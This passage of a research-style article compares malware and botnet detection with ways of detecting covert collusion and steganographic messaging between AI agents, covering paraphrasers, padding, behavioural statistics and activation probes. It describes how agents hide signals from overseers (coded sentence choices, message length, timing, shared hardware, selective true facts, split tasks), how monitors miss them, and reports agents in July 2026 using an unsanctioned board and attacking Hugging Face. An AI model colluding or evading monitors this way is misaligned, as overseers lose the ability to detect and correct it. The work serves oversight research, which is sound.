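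They also built a case where the wording did matter. They trained GPT-3.5 to work out a user's political views from an indirect biography and then agree with them. As an intermediate step, the model had to identify a presidential election, which it indicated only by choosing one of 18 ordinary opening sentences. The model learned to use this code in four of six training runs, and on average it matched the users' views better than models that answered directly. When the researchers trained it to begin with one of the 18 sentences at random, the advantage disappeared, so the benefit came from the link between the sentence and the election rather than from the extra words.

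Anthropic uses a more elaborate comparison, which Roger described in 2025. Researchers collect a model's written reasoning and have another model paraphrase it. They train one model on the original and a second on the paraphrase, then compare their performance. If the first solves 80 per cent of a set of problems and the second solves 71 per cent, the original wording may have contained something useful that the paraphrase removed. If both solve 80 per cent, the test gives no evidence of a code.

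Unfamiliar text can lower a model's performance even if it contains the same information as the original. Training the model on paraphrased reasoning can help it adapt.

Anwar and colleagues compare this test with their own measure, the steganographic gap. They say that, unlike methods that look for unusual text, Anthropic's test does not require knowing what innocent reasoning looks like and can detect codes that are statistically invisible. But they also say it cannot detect codes that resist paraphrasing. If the code is in the choice of topic, both models train on text that contains it, so both can learn it and their scores stay the same. The steganographic gap does not depend on rewording, so it can still reveal such a code.

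A drop in performance doesn't prove that the agents used a code either, because the paraphraser may have left out a step, confused two quantities or made an exact statement vague. An overseer would first have to check that a reader who knows no private convention can use the paraphrased reasoning as well as the original.

The same comparison could improve the paraphraser. Roger and Greenblatt relied on a prompt and left training a paraphraser to future work. Anwar and colleagues use the steganographic gap both to detect hidden reasoning and to suppress it. In principle, a paraphraser could be trained on that measure, rewarded for rewordings that leave the receiver no better informed than an outsider and penalized for those that make the message less useful to the outsider. It could learn to drop an irrelevant remark about shipping, which a paraphraser that only preserved meaning would keep.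 But it would learn to remove only codes that produce a gap on the questions used in its training.

### Templates, padding and batches

An overseer can also limit what agents can send. A code reviewer could fill in a form with the change number, a verdict of "approve" or "reject", and one of five reasons. The task determines the change number, so the reviewer can choose among only ten possible forms, which carry at most about 3.3 bits. The reviewer can't add a phrase such as "this morning". However, the reviewer could still misuse the choice of reason, and the overseer has to let the verdict through because it is the purpose of the message.

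*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes building such limits into an operating system for agents. Agents would exchange only structured messages, and a gateway would check every field against a strict definition. The gateway would also control when messages leave and pad them to hide their length. Zhao and colleagues expect this design to reduce the capacity of hidden channels, but not to eliminate them.

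A message's length and timing can carry information regardless of its content. If an agent sends 412 characters to mean one thing and 890 to mean another, a paraphraser that roughly preserves length will not remove the signal, but padding both messages to 1,000 characters will. An agent could also signal through the pauses between messages. Metere's system can add a random delay to each message, which weakens such a signal but does not remove it. Releasing messages at a fixed rate, with filler when there is nothing to send, closes this channel completely, but urgent messages then have to wait.

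Metere also gives each destination a budget for suspicious content. Text in base64, a common way of writing data as letters and digits, can carry up to 6 bits per character, so a 20-character block would use up to 120 bits of the budget. When the budget runs out, the system delays or blocks further suspicious messages. The budget covers text that a paraphraser cannot sensibly reword, such as `K7 31 K7 09`.

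Metere tested the system against fifteen programs that hide data in text, images and sound. It left no measurable capacity for hidden data on any channel except the average brightness of images, where it could only limit the capacity. Those programs used known types of code, so the result does not rule out codes carried by a message's meaning. Metere accepts that an agent can always convey one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Templates and padding also do not affect signals that bypass messages, as in OpenAI's October test, where agents communicated through shared hardware.

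### What rewording loses

Mistakes do far more harm in a paraphrased message than in a normalized virus, because an agent acts on the message it receives. The second normalizer for Evol altered the program wrongly in three places, which did not matter because nobody was going to run the result. Christodorescu and colleagues produced unpacked files that often could not run, but scanners still recognised them.

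An instruction such as "delete the backups older than 30 days unless the lawyers have asked for them" becomes dangerous if the paraphraser drops the last clause. Code, file names, quotations and error messages often must stay unchanged, and each exception gives agents a place to hide something. Roger and Greenblatt discuss this problem for abbreviations, since a paraphraser may not be able to tell a real one from an invented one that encodes a message. They suggest giving models lower scores in training for text that looks suspiciously hard to paraphrase.

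Motwani and colleagues report that paraphrasing often lowers performance on the agents' tasks. Using a weak model to paraphrase can make this worse, because although it is less likely to understand a code, it is more likely to misunderstand a technical message. Roger and Greenblatt argue that a weaker model can still preserve quality, since rewording an answer is usually easier than writing one. That is plausible for answers to general questions, which made up half of their tests, but less plausible for agents that work on large programs and exchange details few other models could follow.

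Metere suggests introducing these steps gradually. Steps that lose nothing, such as removing invisible characters, can start immediately. Steps that change the wording first run in an audit mode, which shows the operator what they would have altered. Some companies may decide to reword only messages that don't need exact phrasing, and to paraphrase other messages only in copies, as a test.

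## Signatures of behaviour, in programs and in groups of agents

A normalizer rewrites a disguised program until an ordinary signature matches it. Defenders can also leave the program unchanged and check its behaviour against a semantic signature, such as "decrypts a block of memory and then runs it".

### Templates with variables

Christodorescu, Jha and three co-authors designed a detector of this kind in *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection* (2005). The detector uses a template, a short abstract program with variables in place of particular registers. A file matches if some part of it has the same effect on memory as the template, regardless of which registers that part uses or what other instructions it runs in between.

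A template for the toy program from the first section could have four lines:

1. Put 3 in box A.
2. Put 4 in box B.
3. Add box B to box A.
4. Print box A.

A and B stand for any two different boxes. Here are two disguised copies of the program:

- Scattered copy: `904 144 906 173 902 195 274 370`
- Doubling copy: `183 152 255 067 285 380`

The jumps in the scattered copy make the computer run its other instructions in the order `173 144 195 274 370`. Instruction `195` puts a 5 in box 9, which the program never uses again. The doubling copy makes 4 by doubling 2 (`152 255`) and contains a useless `067`. Both copies print 7, and neither contains the old signature `124 212`.

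The next table gives the contents of A and B after each instruction. It leaves out jumps and the final print instruction, because they don't change any box.

| Program | Contents of A and B |
|---|---|
| Template | (3, –) → (3, 4) → (7, 4) |
| Scattered copy, with A = box 7 and B = box 4 | (3, –) → (3, 4) → (3, 4) → (7, 4) |
| Doubling copy, with A = box 8 and B = box 5 | (3, –) → (3, 2) → (3, 4) → (3, 4) → (7, 4) |

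Both copies pass through the template's three states in order, with some extra states in between, so a detector that compared effects on memory this way would recognise both.

The 2005 detector reads the code without running it, so it has to take a shortcut. According to Dalla Preda and colleagues, it first pairs each template instruction with a program instruction that performs the same operation, which determines which box each variable stands for. It then checks that every value the template sets in one line and uses in another stays the same between the matching program instructions.

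In the scattered copy, the detector can pair the four lines with `173`, `144`, `274` and `370`. The only other working instruction, `195`, touches neither box 7 nor box 4, so the copy matches. In the doubling copy, no instruction puts a 4 in a box, so line 2 has no partner and the detector misses the copy.

### Sound and complete detectors

Dalla Preda and colleagues wanted to prove which disguises a detector can detect malware despite, rather than test it on samples. They call a detector complete for a type of disguise if it catches every copy that uses the disguise, and sound if it never flags any other program. In the terms of the first section, a complete detector has a recall of 100 per cent and a sound one has a false-positive rate of 0.

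Many common disguises add states to a program's history but keep the original states in order, as both toy copies do. Dalla Preda and colleagues call these disguises conservative. They include scattering code with jumps, adding junk, adding tests whose outcome is fixed in advance, and replacing an instruction with an equivalent one. The researchers proved that a detector that compares histories of memory states is sound and complete for every conservative disguise. This includes combinations, because conservative disguises applied together are still conservative.

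Renaming the boxes is not conservative, but numbering them in order of first use removes the difference, as it did in the normalizer for the toy computer.

This ideal detector exists only in theory, since a real program can have too many possible histories to compare. The 2005 detector is a practical approximation. Dalla Preda and colleagues proved it complete for scattered code, junk and renamed registers, but not for equivalent instructions, so it fails on the doubling copy.

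Even these proofs assume the detector has two perfect tools. One works out the order in which a program's instructions can run, and the other decides whether a stretch of code leaves a value unchanged. No real tool does either job perfectly. The disguise that Moser and colleagues used to hide where a jump leads attacks the first tool directly.

Some disguises remove states from the history. The metamorphic file in the first section, `152 255 067 183 285 380`, prepares the 4 before the 3, so the state (3, –) never occurs. Dalla Preda and colleagues suggest that the analyst compare only a few important states. If only the final state (7, 4) counts, the file matches again. But any harmless program that ends with 7 in one box and 4 in another also matches, so the analyst has to understand the malware well enough to pick states that distinguish it from harmless programs.

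### Graphs of system calls

Kolbitsch, Milani Comparetti and colleagues report in *Effective and Efficient Malware Detection at the End Host* (2009) that detectors that analyse code this closely can take minutes for a single program. That is too slow for a scanner on a customer's computer. They proposed signatures based on system calls, which a scanner can observe while a program runs.

A virus writer can change the sequence of system calls, so Kolbitsch and colleagues describe malware by a graph rather than a sequence. Each point is a system call, and an arrow connects two calls if the later one uses a value the earlier one produced. Calls with no arrows between them can come in any order.

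One of their graphs describes a variant of the trojan Agent. The program reads an encrypted block of data stored inside itself, decrypts it, and writes the result over a file that belongs to the Windows firewall. It then restarts the firewall, which runs the attacker's code. The graph's arrows show that the data written over the firewall file came from the encrypted block through this particular decryption routine, which distinguishes the trojan from the many legitimate programs that read stored data and write to the disk.

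To check an arrow, a scanner could follow every value through the running program, but this slows the program to a fraction of its normal speed. Kolbitsch and colleagues do that work once, in the laboratory. They run the malware in an emulator and extract the code that turns the output of one call into the input of a later one. On the customer's machine, the scanner watches only the system calls. When a program makes the earlier call, the scanner runs the extracted code on the result and notes the answer. For example, if the extracted code doubles a number and adds 1, and the earlier call returns 20, the scanner waits for a later call that uses 41.

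The researchers built graphs from 300 samples of six malware families, then tried to detect 263 other samples.

| Test samples | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Variants that also appeared among the first 300 | 155 | 92% |
| Other variants of the same families | 108 | 23% |
| All | 263 | 64% |

The graphs worked well on new copies of a known variant but poorly on new variants. Some of the apparent misses may be labelling errors. The researchers took the family names from the antivirus program Kaspersky, and inspecting samples by hand showed that the Agent family in particular contained programs that behaved very differently from one another. They detected only 5 of the 50 Agent samples in the test, but 45 of the 50 samples of the worm Allaple.

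A behaviour graph covered more samples, on average, than a Kaspersky variant label. Kaspersky divided the 300 original samples into 102 variants, while graphs of 44 different behaviours detected 279 of them.

Kolbitsch and colleagues also ran the scanner while using five everyday programs, including two web browsers and an e-mail program, and it flagged none of them. When they set it to assume that every complicated arrow was present, it flagged all five. The calls alone therefore did not separate malware from honest software, and the scanner also had to check how data moved between them. Five programs are too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

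The scanner slowed most tasks by less than 10 per cent. The exception was compiling a large program, which took about 40 per cent longer because it involved almost 5,000 system calls a second.

This method still depends on emulation to obtain the graphs, so malware can avoid revealing its graph by waiting for a trigger or recognising the emulator. Kolbitsch and colleagues left out samples that did nothing noticeable in their test environment. A virus writer can also replace the algorithm that connects two calls. The researchers expect this to take a lot of work, because it is harder to automate than adding junk instructions or changing encryption keys.

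### Detecting a group of machines

A botnet is a group of infected computers, called bots, that take orders from one controller, for example to send spam. In 2008, Gu, Perdisci and colleagues showed in *BotMiner* how to find a botnet without a signature for its malware and without reading its commands. They reasoned that bots have to receive orders and carry them out, and that bots in the same botnet will do both in similar ways.

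BotMiner sits at the edge of a network, such as a university's, and keeps two sets of records, one of which covers who communicates with whom. For each pair of inside machine and outside address, it measures four things over a day: connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It stores each measurement as a histogram with 13 bars, giving 52 numbers per pair. A clustering program then groups machines with similar numbers. To save time, it first makes rough groups from averages and variances, then refines each group using all 52 numbers.

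The other set of records covers suspicious actions, such as scanning other computers for weaknesses, sending spam or downloading programs. BotMiner groups the machines that do the same thing, for example those that scan for the same type of network service.

Neither set of records is enough. Honest file-sharing programs can communicate in patterns much like a botnet's, and ordinary users download programs every day. BotMiner therefore looks for machines that appear together in both. For a machine *h*, the score is

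*s*(*h*) = Σ |*A*<sub>i</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>j</sub>| / |*A*<sub>i</sub> ∪ *A*<sub>j</sub>| + Σ |*A*<sub>i</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>k</sub>| / |*A*<sub>i</sub> ∪ *C*<sub>k</sub>|

Here the *A*s are the action groups that contain the machine, and the *C*s are the communication groups that contain it. The first sum compares action groups of different types, such as scanning and spam. Each fraction is the number of machines in both groups divided by the number in at least one of them. The full formula also lets the operator weight serious actions more heavily, but the prototype weighted all actions equally.

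Suppose machines 1 to 4 scan, machines 2 to 4 send spam, and machines 2 to 6 have similar traffic. Machine 2 belongs to all three groups.

| Groups | In both | In at least one | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning and spam | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Scanning and traffic | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Spam and traffic | 3 | 5 | 0.60 |

Its score is 1.85. Machine 1 only scans and shares no traffic pattern, so it scores 0. Machines 5 and 6 have done nothing suspicious, so BotMiner doesn't score them.

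Gu and colleagues recorded ten days of traffic at Georgia Tech's College of Computing in late 2007, with several hundred active machines a day. They then added traffic from eight botnets, one at a time, to one day's records.

| Botnet | Source of commands | Bots | Bots detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rbot | Chat server | 4 | 4 |
| Sdbot | Chat server | 4 | 4 |
| Spybot | Chat server | 4 | 3 |
| Unnamed, captured in 2004 | Chat server | 259 | 258 |
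| Two botnets built for the test | Website | 8 | 8 |
| Storm | Other bots | 13 | 13 |
| Nugache | Other bots, encrypted | 82 | 82 |

BotMiner found 372 of the 374 bots. It could group the Nugache machines even though their messages were encrypted, because encryption did not hide the timing and size of the traffic. On the ten days without added botnets, it wrongly flagged between 0 and 9 machines a day, at most about 1 per cent. Many of these had downloaded programs from websites not on the researchers' list of trusted sites.

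The detection figures look somewhat better than the evidence warrants. For the botnet with 259 bots, the researchers had only a seven-minute recording of its commands, which told the bots to scan, and they assumed that BotMiner would have detected the scanning. The Storm recording contained no spam because the researchers had disabled that function for legal reasons, but a complete copy of Storm that they ran separately sent a great deal of it.

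A controller who knows how BotMiner works could try to evade it by having bots randomise their traffic, imitate ordinary users, act very slowly, or wait several days between receiving an order and carrying it out. Gu and colleagues argue that most of these measures make the botnet less useful. For example, a bot that sends one spam message a day is hard to notice but earns its owner little. They accept that imitation of normal traffic and covert channels are a problem for every detector that relies on traffic.

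The controller could also give each bot a different task. Gu and colleagues' definition of a botnet excludes machines that do unrelated things under separate orders. This exclusion is a serious gap for AI agents, because dividing a job into different tasks is one of the main reasons to use several agents.

### Monitors that judge meaning

The closest thing to a semantic template for agents is a description of forbidden conduct that a monitor model compares with their messages. For the two code reviewers, the description could be "two reviewers agree to approve each other's changes without reading them". "Let's wave each other's changes through" and "I'll trust your patches if you trust mine" both fit this description, although they share almost no words. The monitor ignores differences that don't affect the meaning, as the template's variables do in malware detection.

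Such a monitor can also report encoded messages as unreadable, even if it cannot match them to the description. If the agents use steganography, it has nothing to report, because the visible message is harmless.

A monitor may misjudge a message even when its meaning is plain. In Denamganaï's simulated markets, monitor models either missed openly stated intentions or flagged nearly all the innocent markets.

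Nobody can prove such a monitor sound or complete the way Dalla Preda and colleagues could for a malware detector. Their proofs rely on exact definitions of what a program does and how a disguise changes it. No comparable definition of a message's meaning exists, so an overseer has to measure the monitor's errors on examples, and the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

The false alarms in the market also resemble those of Kolbitsch and colleagues' scanner when it ignored the arrows. Honest sellers talk about prices, just as honest programs write to the disk. A price agreement would differ in that one seller proposes a minimum, another accepts it, and both then keep to it. A monitor with access to both messages and actions could raise an alarm only after detecting all three steps. If the agreement were steganographic, the first two steps would be hidden, and the monitor could use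 only the sellers' prices.

### Mutual information between agents

BotMiner needed no decryption because it measured what bots did and when. Several tests for collusion between agents likewise measure only joint behaviour. They require logs of actions and outcomes, unlike probes, which require access to a model's internal activations.

Ghanem gives the example of a purchasing platform where AI agents bid for contracts on behalf of competing suppliers. Some of the agents secretly decide who will win each round and at what price. Each bid looks reasonable and no single transcript is incriminating, but the customer pays too much.

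Suppose two of the suppliers each bid either low or high. Over many rounds, the platform records how often each combination occurs.

| | Supplier 2 bids low | Supplier 2 bids high |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier 1 bids low | 10% | 40% |
| Supplier 1 bids high | 40% | 10% |

Each supplier bids low half the time, which is unremarkable. Together, though, they usually avoid bidding low in the same round. Mutual information measures how much one supplier's bid reveals about the other's:

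*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

In the formula, *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share of rounds with a particular combination, and *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) are the shares of each supplier's bid on its own. If the bids were independent, each combination would occur in 25 per cent of rounds and the mutual information would be 0. If the suppliers took turns without exception, it would be 1 bit, because one bid would completely determine the other. For the table it is

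0.8 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits

Denamganaï cites 2022 work by Bonjour and colleagues, who used the mutual information in agents' joint actions to detect collusion. The measure depends only on actions, so it gives the same result whether the suppliers agreed in plain words, in cipher, through the choice of a greeting or without any message. It doesn't show that the suppliers agreed on anything, since the same table could arise if each had spare capacity only in alternate months.

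This result is weaker than BotMiner's in one respect, because bidding high is legal and only the pattern is suspicious. Scanning and spam are already suspicious, so a group of machines that do them together needs little further explanation.

### Comparing repeated runs

Mutual information can also measure how closely what an agent writes is related to what happens afterwards. For example, *X* could be whether Supplier 1 mentions a shortage of steel, and *Y* could be who wins the contract. A single round gives almost no evidence about the connection, so the test needs many rounds or many runs of the same situation. Ghanem proposes a detector that uses this measure as its main signal. It is intended for codes carried by the choice of what to say, which survive paraphrasing and which the partner-outsider test misses.

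An estimate from a limited number of rounds is rarely exactly 0, even for independent agents, so an overseer needs to know how large a value could arise by chance. A permutation test provides the comparison. The overseer deliberately mismatches the records, for example by pairing Supplier 1's remarks with the results of suppliers that have nothing to do with it, and calculates the measure again for each false pairing. Ghanem expresses the difference as

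*z* = (*g* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *g* is the value for the real pairing, and *μ* and *σ* are the average and the standard deviation of the values for the shuffled ones. If the real pairing gives 0.28 bits, and the shuffled pairings average 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.05, then *z* is 5. The connection between these particular suppliers stands out clearly from what the overseer would expect if identities did not matter.

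The test assumes that suppliers who don't collude are interchangeable. But two companies that buy steel from the same mill will react to the same shortage, and the shuffled pairings will not reproduce this connection.

*Audit the Whisper* (2025) takes the repeated-run approach. Ghanem notes that it needs only records of the agents' behaviour, so one company could apply it to agents that belong to others. In the paper's experiments, however, the colluding agents could vary their code only within a fixed family and had no tools or lasting memory. An agent that can open files and run programs has many more ways to send a signal, which the experiments do not cover.

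Repeated runs are easier to arrange in a laboratory than in a business. A company can rerun a simulated auction a hundred times from the same starting conditions, but real contracts differ in size, date and product. An overseer of real contracts has to treat unlike cases as repeats or wait a long time for enough similar ones.

### Measuring the loss to everyone else

*Colosseum* (2026) measures the harm that collusion does. Ghanem describes it as a behavioural method based on regret, the game theory term for the difference between the best possible result and the actual one.

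Suppose four agents share a company's computers, and the best schedule would let them finish 40 jobs a day. Two of the agents start giving each other priority.

| | Best schedule | Actual schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished by the two favoured agents | 8 | 12 |
| Jobs finished by the other two | 32 | 18 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

The regret is 10 jobs a day. The overseer can calculate it without reading any messages, so disguising them does not affect it.

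Poor scheduling also produces regret, so the total alone can't distinguish it from hidden coordination. The distribution across agents is more informative. If all four agents had finished fewer jobs than they should, incompetence would be the likelier cause. Here two agents gained while the company lost, which gives the overseer a reason to look at how those two treat each other.

To calculate regret, the overseer has to know the best possible result. That is easy in a test that uses a puzzle with a known solution, but hard when agents write software or negotiate contracts. Regret also misses coordination that leaves the measured total unchanged. For example, two agents that agreed to hide each other's mistakes from an auditor might still finish all 40 jobs.

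Colosseum, like Audit the Whisper, works without access to the models. Ghanem notes that nobody has tested it against agents that keep changing their code in response to the detector. This matters less for a detector that measures harm than for one that measures messages, because agents can't benefit from collusion without causing the harm. They could still cause it more slowly, as a bot can send spam more slowly, and accept a smaller gain.

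### Coordinating through true statements

Agents can coordinate without saying anything false or forbidden, or sending hidden messages. Suppose a company asks three agents which of two suppliers, North or South, it should buy from. One reports that North delivered late twice last year. Another says that South has just renewed its safety certificate, and the third says that a competitor has signed a contract with South. All three statements are true and relevant. All three agents also know that South delivered late nine times, but none mentions it.

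The agents influence the decision through their choice of facts, so a monitor that checks each statement finds nothing wrong, and paraphrasing the messages doesn't remove the influence. Replaying the messages to the manager who makes the decision would show that they are persuasive, but wouldn't distinguish them from honest advice, which is also persuasive.

To see the problem, the overseer has to compare what the agents said with what they could have said. Suppose each agent had several facts to choose from, half of them favourable to South. Three agents choosing at random would all favour South with a probability of (1/2)<sup>3</sup>, or one in eight, which is too high for one such decision to be evidence of anything. The probability that they would all do so in ten separate decisions, with a similar choice of facts each time, is (1/8)<sup>10</sup>, about one in a billion.

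The calculation assumes that the agents choose independently, but copies of one model don't. They may all give safety certificates more weight than delivery dates. So the figure would rule out chance but not shared habits. The overseer could give the same facts to fresh copies that have had no contact with one another. If they also favour South every time, the habit comes from their training, and the company's problem is biased advice rather than hidden coordination.

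### Dividing a task between instances

A harmful task can also be split into harmless parts, each done by a different instance and checked separately by a monitor. For example, one instance lists the appointment times at a clinic, without names. Another lists when each employee left the office early. A third compares two columns of times and returns the matching rows. The combined results reveal which employees are patients.

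Chu warns that attacks on agents may also take weeks, but none of the benchmarks Chu surveyed tests for threats that build up over several sessions.

BotMiner would not help much here, because it groups machines that do the same suspicious thing, and these instances do different things, none of them suspicious. The graphs of Kolbitsch and colleagues suit the problem better. An overseer could draw each instance's tool calls as points, with an arrow wherever one instance uses data that another produced. The graph would show that the two columns in the last step came from a clinic and from staff records.

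The arrows would be harder to check than in malware. Malware transformed data by a fixed routine, so the scanner on a customer's computer could predict the exact value a later call would use. A language model may round the times, describe them in a sentence or sort them differently on each occasion. The overseer could instead label sensitive data and give the same label to everything an instance writes after reading it, but in a busy company almost every document would soon carry every label.

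The instances don't need to know about the plan. If a person or a single agent divided the work, the others have not coordinated in the sense used here. The graph would show the combined result either way, but the overseer would still have to find out who arranged it.

### Choosing which agents to compare

BotMiner worked partly because a group of machines with nearly identical traffic was unusual on the campus network. Gu and colleagues explain that bots follow the same programmed routine, whereas the other machines belonged to people with different habits.

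Identical behaviour is normal among AI agents. A company may run thousands of copies of one model with almost the same prompt. A program that grouped agents by the rhythm of their messages would put all these copies together, so the overseer has to group them some other way.

Comparing every agent with every other agent is not practical. The roughly 1,200 agents of July 2026 made up about 719,000 possible pairs, so a test with a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would flag around 719 pairs even if no agents had colluded. They also made up about 287 million possible groups of three.

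Records of contact can narrow the search. In July, the agents that used the unsanctioned message board formed an obvious group, regardless of what they posted. In BotMiner's terms, this group and the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face overlap by 700/1,200, or 0.58. An overseer with both lists could have calculated this without reading any messages, but only if someone had recorded who used the board.

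Contact records omit channels that nobody knows about, such as the shared hardware in OpenAI's October test. An overseer can instead compare agents that could benefit from each other's actions. On the purchasing platform, those are the suppliers that bid for the same contracts. This method can also miss coordination between agents that work for different companies, because the platform may not have records of all their dealings. Gu and colleagues had a similar problem with controllers who give different orders to the bots in each network. They recommended placing monitors in many networks and combining the records, but competing companies may be unwilling to share theirs.

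Once the overseer has a suspicious pair, the best comparison may be with how the same agents treat others. Suppose one of the two code reviewers approved 18 of its partner's last 30 changes without opening the files, but only 3 of 60 changes from everyone else. General carelessness or training shared with other copies would not explain the difference, because either would affect how the reviewer handles everyone's code. The partner's changes might be shorter or less risky, so the overseer should compare changes of similar size and importance. If the difference remains, the overseer has found favourable treatment of one partner without decoding "this morning", and knows whose messages to replay.

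## Reading agents' internal activations

Replay, paraphrasing and behavioural tests all work with what agents write and do. A company that runs the models itself can also examine their activations, the long lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. Each layer of the model computes a new list from the previous one. If the activations reflect that an agent is colluding, the agent cannot hide it just by rewording its messages.

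The closest antivirus practice to reading activations is searching an emulated program's memory for a known string. But nobody knows in advance what collusion looks like in a model's activations, so researchers have to learn the pattern from examples.

### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations. They first record the activations of agents they know to be colluding and of agents they know to be honest, usually at the end of a message and at layers near the middle of the model. A standard statistical method, logistic regression, then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum separates the two groups as well as possible. For a new agent, the probe computes the same sum:

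*s* = *w*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here the *z*s are the agent's activations, on a common scale, and the *w*s are the weights. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but suppose there are only two, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, and four agents have each just sent a message.

| Agent | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2, 1 | 2.0 |
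| 3 | −0.5, 0 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 0.5, −1 | −0.5 |

### Combining the scores

Agents 1 and 2 stand out, but an overseer who wants to know whether anyone in the group is colluding needs a single number for the group. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) compares five ways to get one.

Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, here 2.2. Deception Split assumes that exactly two of the four agents collude, and subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 2.1 − (−0.4) = 2.5. The Asymmetry Probe is a second classifier that uses the variance, range and average of the scores together with the Deception Split. Sorted Concatenation joins the agents' full activations end to end, in order of their scores, and trains a classifier on the result. Activation Alignment measures how similar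 the agents' activations are, without using the scores, on the theory that encoding or decoding a hidden message changes how an agent processes the conversation.

An overseer rarely knows how many agents are colluding. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore use a scan, which tries groups of every size. For a suspected group *C* and the remaining agents *R*, it computes

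*S*(*C*) = (average score in *C* − average score in *R*) / √(1/|*C*| + 1/|*R*|)

and picks the group with the highest value. In the example, agents 1 and 2 together give 2.5 / √(1/2 + 1/2) = 2.5. Agent 1 alone gives 1.8 / √(1 + 1/3), or about 1.56, and so do agents 1, 2 and 3 together. The scan correctly settles on the pair.

For any group size, the best group consists of the highest scorers, so the scan would need only 1,199 comparisons for the 1,200 agents of July 2026, rather than one for every possible group. This shortcut works because the scan uses one score per agent. For the same reason, the scan can't detect two agents whose scores are ordinary but whose relationship is unusual.

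### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues tested their methods on NARCBench, a set of simulated group tasks in three parts. The first part, Core, has 50 committee decisions from 17 fields. In one, a hospital committee chooses which of two patients will get a liver. The hospital's largest benefactor favours the patient with the weaker medical case, and two of the four agents have secret instructions to get that patient chosen without mentioning the benefactor. Those two first confer in private, then all four discuss the case and vote. In a second version of each scenario, all four agents are honest.

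The researchers kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders coordinated and voted for their target. They tested the probe on each of the 17 fields after training it on the other 16. On each of the four open models, several of the five methods reached an AUROC of 1.00.

The other two parts test whether a probe trained on committees works elsewhere. Transfer has six other kinds of task, such as slipping a security flaw past code reviewers or steering analysts toward a particular stock. In Stego, a blackjack game, one agent counts cards and signals the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a new code the two invent before each game. The table gives the AUROC of the best of the five methods in each case.

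| Model | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

In the blackjack experiment, reading the agents' conversation hardly helped to detect collusion. According to Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*, a monitor based on Claude Sonnet 5 marked every game as collusion, including the honest ones. When Rose and colleagues gave a Claude Sonnet monitor a few examples first, it still caught only 11 of 20 colluding pairs.

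But the best method varied from model to model, and an overseer would have to choose one in advance. For GPT-OSS-20B on blackjack, Activation Alignment scored 0.99 while Deception Split scored 0.40, worse than chance.

The Transfer results also look weaker at a strict threshold. With Llama, the best method caught 38 per cent of collusion at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Mohsin and Rahman later ran the NARCBench code on the activations that Rose and colleagues had released. They confirmed the perfect score on Core, but on Transfer the best method for each model reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.85 and caught 17 to 23 per cent of collusion at the same false-positive rate. Part of the difference may arise because Rose and colleagues averaged the AUROC over the task types, whereas Mohsin and Rahman pooled all the runs, so scores from code review had to be comparable with scores from stock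 analysis. The recall figures from both analyses are imprecise because Transfer has at most 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm puts the false-positive rate above 1 per cent.

### Scoring after the vote

Mohsin and Rahman suspected that the near-perfect results had less to do with collusion than it seemed. They built a larger test with 1,000 attempts at collusion and 1,900 comparison episodes without any, using committees of three to eight agents that all ran on the model Qwen3-14B.

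Mohsin and Rahman's first objection is about timing. In NARCBench, a collusion run counts only if the colluders voted for their target, and the researchers score the run after the vote, so the evidence includes the votes that define success. To show how much this matters, Mohsin and Rahman used a rule that involves no model and flags an episode if anyone voted for the target. The rule had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it.

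The same change in timing hurt monitors that read the discussion. The performance of two language models that judged whether each agent was secretly coordinating fell from 0.97 to 0.67. Scoring before the vote is also more useful, because an overseer can still prevent the harm and the score covers the 588 attempts that failed.

### Colluders and refusers

The second objection is that, in earlier tests, every colluder had been told to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting which agents had been told to collude, whatever they then did.

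Rose and colleagues took some precautions against this. They varied the wording of the instructions and gave all four agents an identical prompt for the final vote, but the colluders' instructions were still in the text the model had processed before that prompt. They also trained a control probe to distinguish one random half of the honest agents from the other. It failed, as it should, but neither half had been told to collude, so the control could not show whether the main probe was responding to such an instruction.

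Mohsin and Rahman added refusers, agents that received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a note that they had decided not to take part. The refusers then declined in the private channel. A probe trained using NARCBench's method could not tell colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt AcMAS, a published detector that flags agents whose activations differ from normal. It flagged 88 per cent of colluders and 85 per cent of refusers. It also flagged 76 per cent of agents that were coordinating honestly, after the chair had privately asked them to examine the evidence together.

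They then trained their own probe, using refusers and other innocent agents as negative examples. It looked excellent, with an AUROC of 1.00 between colluders and refusers. It caught 86 per cent of attempts before the vote, with a 1 per cent false-positive rate, while the best text monitor caught 25 per cent.

To find out what the probe was using, Mohsin and Rahman deleted the secret instruction and the private messages from each agent's context. They then ran the agents' public messages through the model again and recorded the new activations. If the probe had been detecting a decision that showed in the agents' writing, most of the difference should have remained.

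| Agents' model and task | AUROC with the instruction | AUROC without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, committee | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-14B, code review | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-32B, committee | 1.00 | 0.77 |
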